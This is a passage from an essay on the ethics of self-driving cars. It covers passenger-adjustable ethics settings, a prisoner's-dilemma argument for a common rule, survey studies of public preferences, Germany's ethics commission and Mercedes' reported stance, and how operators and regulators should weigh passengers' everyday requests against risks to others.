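Extreme settings cause a worse problem. A passenger who sets $x$ to 0.99 values their life at 99 times a stranger's. The car would then kill a pedestrian for certain to avoid a 2% chance of killing the passenger, because $0.99 \times 0.02$ is more than $0.01 \times 1$. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should excuse this. They leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow, and say that a manufacturer whose knob permits an illegal choice should be liable too. So a common rule must still limit how far the knob can turn. In a rule hierarchy, that limit would rank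 above the passenger's chosen weight.

### The case for one setting

Gogoll and Müller argued in 2017 that personal settings would leave everyone worse off, including the people who chose them. They described the choice of settings as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and end up with a result that neither wanted.

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between an impartial car and a protective one, which always puts its own passenger first. The numbers below are invented and show each person's risk of dying in traffic, in a fixed unit.

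| | Ben's car is impartial | Ben's car is protective |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's car is impartial** | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 5, Ben 2 |
| **Ana's car is protective** | Ana 2, Ben 5 | Ana 4, Ben 4 |

If Ben's car is impartial, Ana can lower her risk from 3 to 2 by choosing a protective car. If his is protective, she can lower it from 5 to 4. She is safer with a protective car whatever Ben chooses, and the same is true for him. They both choose protective cars and have a risk of 4 each, when they could have had 3 with two impartial cars. Ana can't fix this alone, because switching to an impartial car would raise her risk to 5.

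According to Gogoll and Müller, even people who start with a "moral" setting would eventually switch once they saw selfish drivers taking advantage of them. Bracanović quotes their solution, in which the government binds manufacturers to a single maxim: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

The result assumes, among other things, that Ana cares only about herself. If she counts Ben's risk at a fraction $a$ of her own, the impartial car is better for her when $3+3a < 2+5a$, that is, when $a$ is above one half. The threshold is the same if Ben's car is protective. Someone who cares about a stranger a little more than half as much as about themselves would therefore choose the impartial car without any law.

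The table also assumes that protection does more harm than good overall. Each protective car lowers its owner's risk by 1 and raises the other person's by 2. If it raised the other person's risk by only 0.5, Ana and Ben would each face a risk of 2.5 when both had protective cars, and they would have no reason to want a rule against such cars.

Ana and Ben also face the same dangers as each other, but not everyone on the road does. A pedestrian who never rides in these cars has no setting to choose and gains nothing from settings that protect riders. Riders as a group might even benefit from endangering pedestrians. If so, the reason to stop them is that they would be harming other people, whether or not the rule also helps riders.

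Taxi fleets have different incentives because one company chooses the setting for all its cars. If Ana and Ben are both riding in its taxis, the company has no reason to favor one over the other, and the impartial setting gives its customers the lowest total risk. But apart from the law and its reputation, the company has no similar reason to care about pedestrians or a competitor's riders.

Finally, the table leaves out people who would refuse to ride in an impartial car. Suppose someone who keeps driving their own car faces a risk of 10. If the rule deters a share $s$ of would-be riders, the average risk is $3(1-s)+10s$, which is higher than the 4 under selfish settings once $s$ passes one seventh, or about 14%. Beyond that point, the rule would do more harm than the selfish settings it replaced, even without counting the danger that human drivers pose to others.

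People who agree on having a common rule may still disagree about what it should be. Contissa and colleagues give an example in which staying on course would kill one pedestrian with probability 0.9, while swerving would kill each of three passers-by with probability 0.6. A rule that minimises expected deaths would keep the car on course, because swerving raises expected deaths from 0.9 to 1.8. Another proposal, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the risk to the worst-off person, so the car would swerve to reduce that risk from 0.9 to 0.6. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. Someone who didn't know which of the four people they would be would have a 22.5% chance of dying if the car stayed on course and a 45% chance if it swerved.

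### What people say they would ride in

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) tested whether people want impartial cars. They ran six online surveys of US residents between June and November 2015.

| Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved when it saved one; approval rose with the number saved |
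| 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, imagining a family member with you? | Median of 19 out of 100 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for a protective one |
| 267 | How would you divide 100 points among different programs? | A car that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement was below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
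| 393 | Would you buy a car if the government regulated this choice? | Median likelihood of 21 with regulation, 59 without |

Many respondents wanted other people to have impartial cars but wanted a protective one for themselves, as Gogoll and Müller's argument predicts. But they disliked the regulation that would solve this problem by requiring impartial cars. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a rule could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays a safer technology.

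A median of 21 instead of 59 is a large gap, but respondents didn't have to buy anything, and no such car was on sale. They weren't necessarily representative of the country, and the scenarios told them exactly who would die. Bonnefon and colleagues also caution that attitudes to such a new issue might not last.

Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) suggest in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* that the questions may have caused some of the conflict. Some scenarios asked people to imagine themselves in the car but not on the pavement, although anyone who buys a car is also a pedestrian. People who imagined both positions might want the impartial car for themselves. The paper reported no new data to support this proposal.

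Later experiments confirm that perspective matters. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021), people were most willing to sacrifice the passenger when they took the pedestrian's perspective and least willing when they took the passenger's. Saving more pedestrians increased support for the sacrifice in every group, but didn't remove the passengers' bias towards themselves. These results don't answer Martin and colleagues' question, because each participant took only one perspective, so they can't show what someone would choose after considering both.

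*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) provides better evidence about ordinary driving. The researchers showed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany a driverless car between two other road users and let them move it left or right. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and it became more likely the closer the car was to another road user. The middle position was safest for the driverless car. On average, people moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer occupants, leaving more room for the fuller one.

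Participants did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the driverless car, so they accepted a small extra risk for the sake of strangers. In a follow-up, 92% of 108 participants correctly said that the middle position had the lowest collision risk, so most people probably understood what they were giving up. The positions were hypothetical, and nobody had to choose a car to buy. Still, people who refuse a car that might sacrifice them may be quite willing to ride in one that shares small risks fairly.

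### Should a car compare lives at all?

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected opinions about crashes on a far larger scale. Visitors judged whether a driverless car should swerve or continue when each option would kill different characters, who varied by age, sex, fitness and social status. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (2019) reports more than 40 million judgements. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2023), the strongest preferences worldwide were to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

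A popular preference isn't necessarily a good design rule. In 2017, a commission appointed by Germany's transport minister said that when a crash is unavoidable, cars must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition, according to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian research centre. Favouring younger people, as Moral Machine participants did, would break that rule. The commission also said that cars should damage property rather than injure people, and that it must always be clear whether the human or the computer is driving.

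According to Bracanović, the commission went further and rejected sacrificing one person to save several. It also worried that a state-imposed "correct" answer would take a moral decision away from the individual. The commission's position conflicts with Gogoll and Müller's rule, but it doesn't support an egoistic knob either, because a passenger who uses one is also setting a value on other people's lives.

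In October 2016, Mercedes-Benz's manager of driver assistance systems, Christoph von Hugo, reportedly told *Car and Driver* that the company's driverless cars would protect their occupants first. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* quotes him as saying, "Save the one in the car." According to Fortune (2016), his reason was that a car that sacrifices itself to save people can't predict what will happen to them afterward.

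Mercedes then said that von Hugo had been misquoted, and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives. *All things equal* (2025), a study of experts' views on such dilemmas, still repeats that Mercedes planned to put occupants first and presumes the motive was commercial. In any case, von Hugo's reported reason doesn't justify giving passengers priority. If saving a pedestrian is less certain than saving a passenger, the car can use a lower probability in its calculation without giving the pedestrian's life less weight.

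Bracanović argues that cars should have no ethics settings, or programmed rules for choosing one life over another. He says an egoistic setting uses other people merely as a means, and a mandatory setting does the same to anyone the state's rule sacrifices. He doesn't think a public vote would solve this, because a majority can be wrong.

A car without such settings still needs a default. It could brake and stay in its lane. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that people in one study preferred this default even when it didn't produce the best outcome. The rule would avoid ranking people by age or status, and a developer can defend it as predictable. But it isn't neutral, because a developer who chooses it knows that the harm will fall on whoever is in the lane.

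The bigger objection to these dilemmas is that they are rare and leave out most of what a driving system decides. Krügel and Uhl point out that philosophers usually assume a crash is certain and argue about who should be hurt, while engineers concentrate on preventing the crash. In ordinary driving, every car constantly distributes small risks among road users. Krügel and Uhl describe a Google patent in which a car could move away from a large vehicle on one side even if that left less room for a smaller one on the other. The patent isn't evidence that any car does this, but somebody has to choose the car's position in the lane on every trip.

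### Applying the arguments to ordinary wishes

Millar's argument fits a restroom stop better than it fits the tunnel case, though he might consider the stop too minor for it. The passenger knows how urgent the need is and bears almost all the consequences. A company that refuses such a stop for the passenger's own good is paternalistic in the way Millar describes.

Even this request imposes some risk on others. An 8-minute detour at 30 km/h adds 4 km of driving. At the human rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, cited earlier, the detour carries about a 1 in 207,000 chance of a crash. A rule that allowed only requests that carry no risk to others would forbid the detour and the trip itself. A better test is whether a request imposes more danger than the law already lets people impose by driving. The restroom stop passes this test easily, as do a scenic route and a gentler ride.

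A faster style is harder to judge because the benefit and the risk go to different people. Suppose a passenger on a motorway asks the car to follow 1 second behind the vehicle ahead instead of 2. At 100 km/h, this shortens the gap from about 56 metres to 28. The passenger arrives 1 second earlier if the traffic ahead keeps the same speed, but the people in front have much less protection when they brake suddenly. Brisk acceleration on an empty road saves more time and endangers fewer people, so a developer shouldn't combine it with close following in one "fast" mode.

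Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma fits everyday driving better than rare crashes. A car that keeps cutting into gaps may save its passenger a minute while making the cars behind it brake. If every car does this, traffic slows and everyone is less safe, but a passenger who asks for courteous driving will lose time to those who don't. A common limit on close following and cutting in would prevent this. Passengers could still choose freely within that limit.

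Small harms need a common rule because they add up across many rides. In the earlier example, stopping in a bus lane instead of at a petrol station saved the passenger a 4-minute detour and a 5-minute wait for a restroom. If the stop delayed a bus carrying 40 people by 20 seconds, they would lose about 13 minutes between them. If no bus came, the passenger could fairly say that the stop had hurt nobody. But if 1 in 100 of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides included such a stop, there would be 4,000 a week, and some would force cyclists out into traffic. The city should decide whether to allow brief stops when no bus or cyclist is near, because the people who use the lane can hold it to account in a way they can't with a passenger or a taxi company.

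Harm to others is therefore a good guide to where a passenger's authority ends, but it doesn't settle every case. A medical emergency may justify imposing a risk on others that being late for a meeting doesn't. It also doesn't settle whether the safety of a man attacking a car, as happened in San Francisco, should count as much as that of the passengers he is threatening.

### Who should measure the harm

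Passengers can't estimate how much danger a driving style creates, and they have a reason to guess low. Companies have the data, but they also want to please their customers. Contissa and colleagues suspect that if manufacturers chose the ethical setting, competition would push them to protect whoever was buying or renting the car. Insurers would have a financial reason to measure the danger accurately, but a passenger rich enough to pay a higher premium could still choose a more dangerous style.

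Comparing driving styles by crash counts alone would also take a long time. Suppose a faster style causes 20% more crashes than a normal one. A researcher would need about 220 crashes in the normal group and 264 in the faster one to be reasonably confident that the difference wasn't due to chance. At the human crash rate, each group would have to drive roughly 180 million km. A regulator shouldn't wait for that many crashes, so it would need earlier signs, such as hard braking by other cars, near misses and the distance left to cyclists.

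It would be best to separate measuring the risk from deciding how much is acceptable. Companies could supply the records, independent assessors could estimate how much risk each driving style shifts, and a public authority could then set the limit. The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), by an independent expert group, moves in this direction. Krügel and Uhl say it calls for cars to adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users and draws attention to the ethics of how cars distribute risk. They would rather have a public debate about those principles than leave them to manufacturers.

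Such a debate could use surveys without treating them as votes. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book in which Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair insist that "we the people have to decide" whom cars save. They are right that a private company shouldn't settle that question alone. But Bracanović's warning about majorities applies too, since most people ride in cars more often than they cycle. An authority that followed the average preference could give cyclists too little room. It could avoid this by setting a minimum level of protection for cyclists before letting passengers choose.

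### What the operator's interest is worth

An operator may object to a harmless request, such as a short wait at a café, because it costs money. That cost deserves some weight, since the company never promised unlimited use of its car. But the operator can charge for the time. If a car earns $30 an hour, a 3-minute wait costs $1.50. If the passenger agrees to pay that, the objection no longer holds, unless the car is blocking the kerb or someone else urgently needs it.

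Charging for every minute would be unfair to people who need restrooms often because of illness, pregnancy or age. The operator could instead include one short stop in every fare. If 1 ride in 20 used a $1.50 stop, the average cost would be 7.5 cents a ride. More people would probably use a free stop, but even if 1 ride in 5 did, the average would be only 30 cents a ride.

An operator might have other commercial reasons to refuse, such as steering riders towards a business that pays the operator. Those reasons should carry no weight against a harmless request, because they don't benefit the passenger or anyone waiting for a car. The operator can still advertise the business if it labels the advertisement and takes the passenger to the restroom they asked for.
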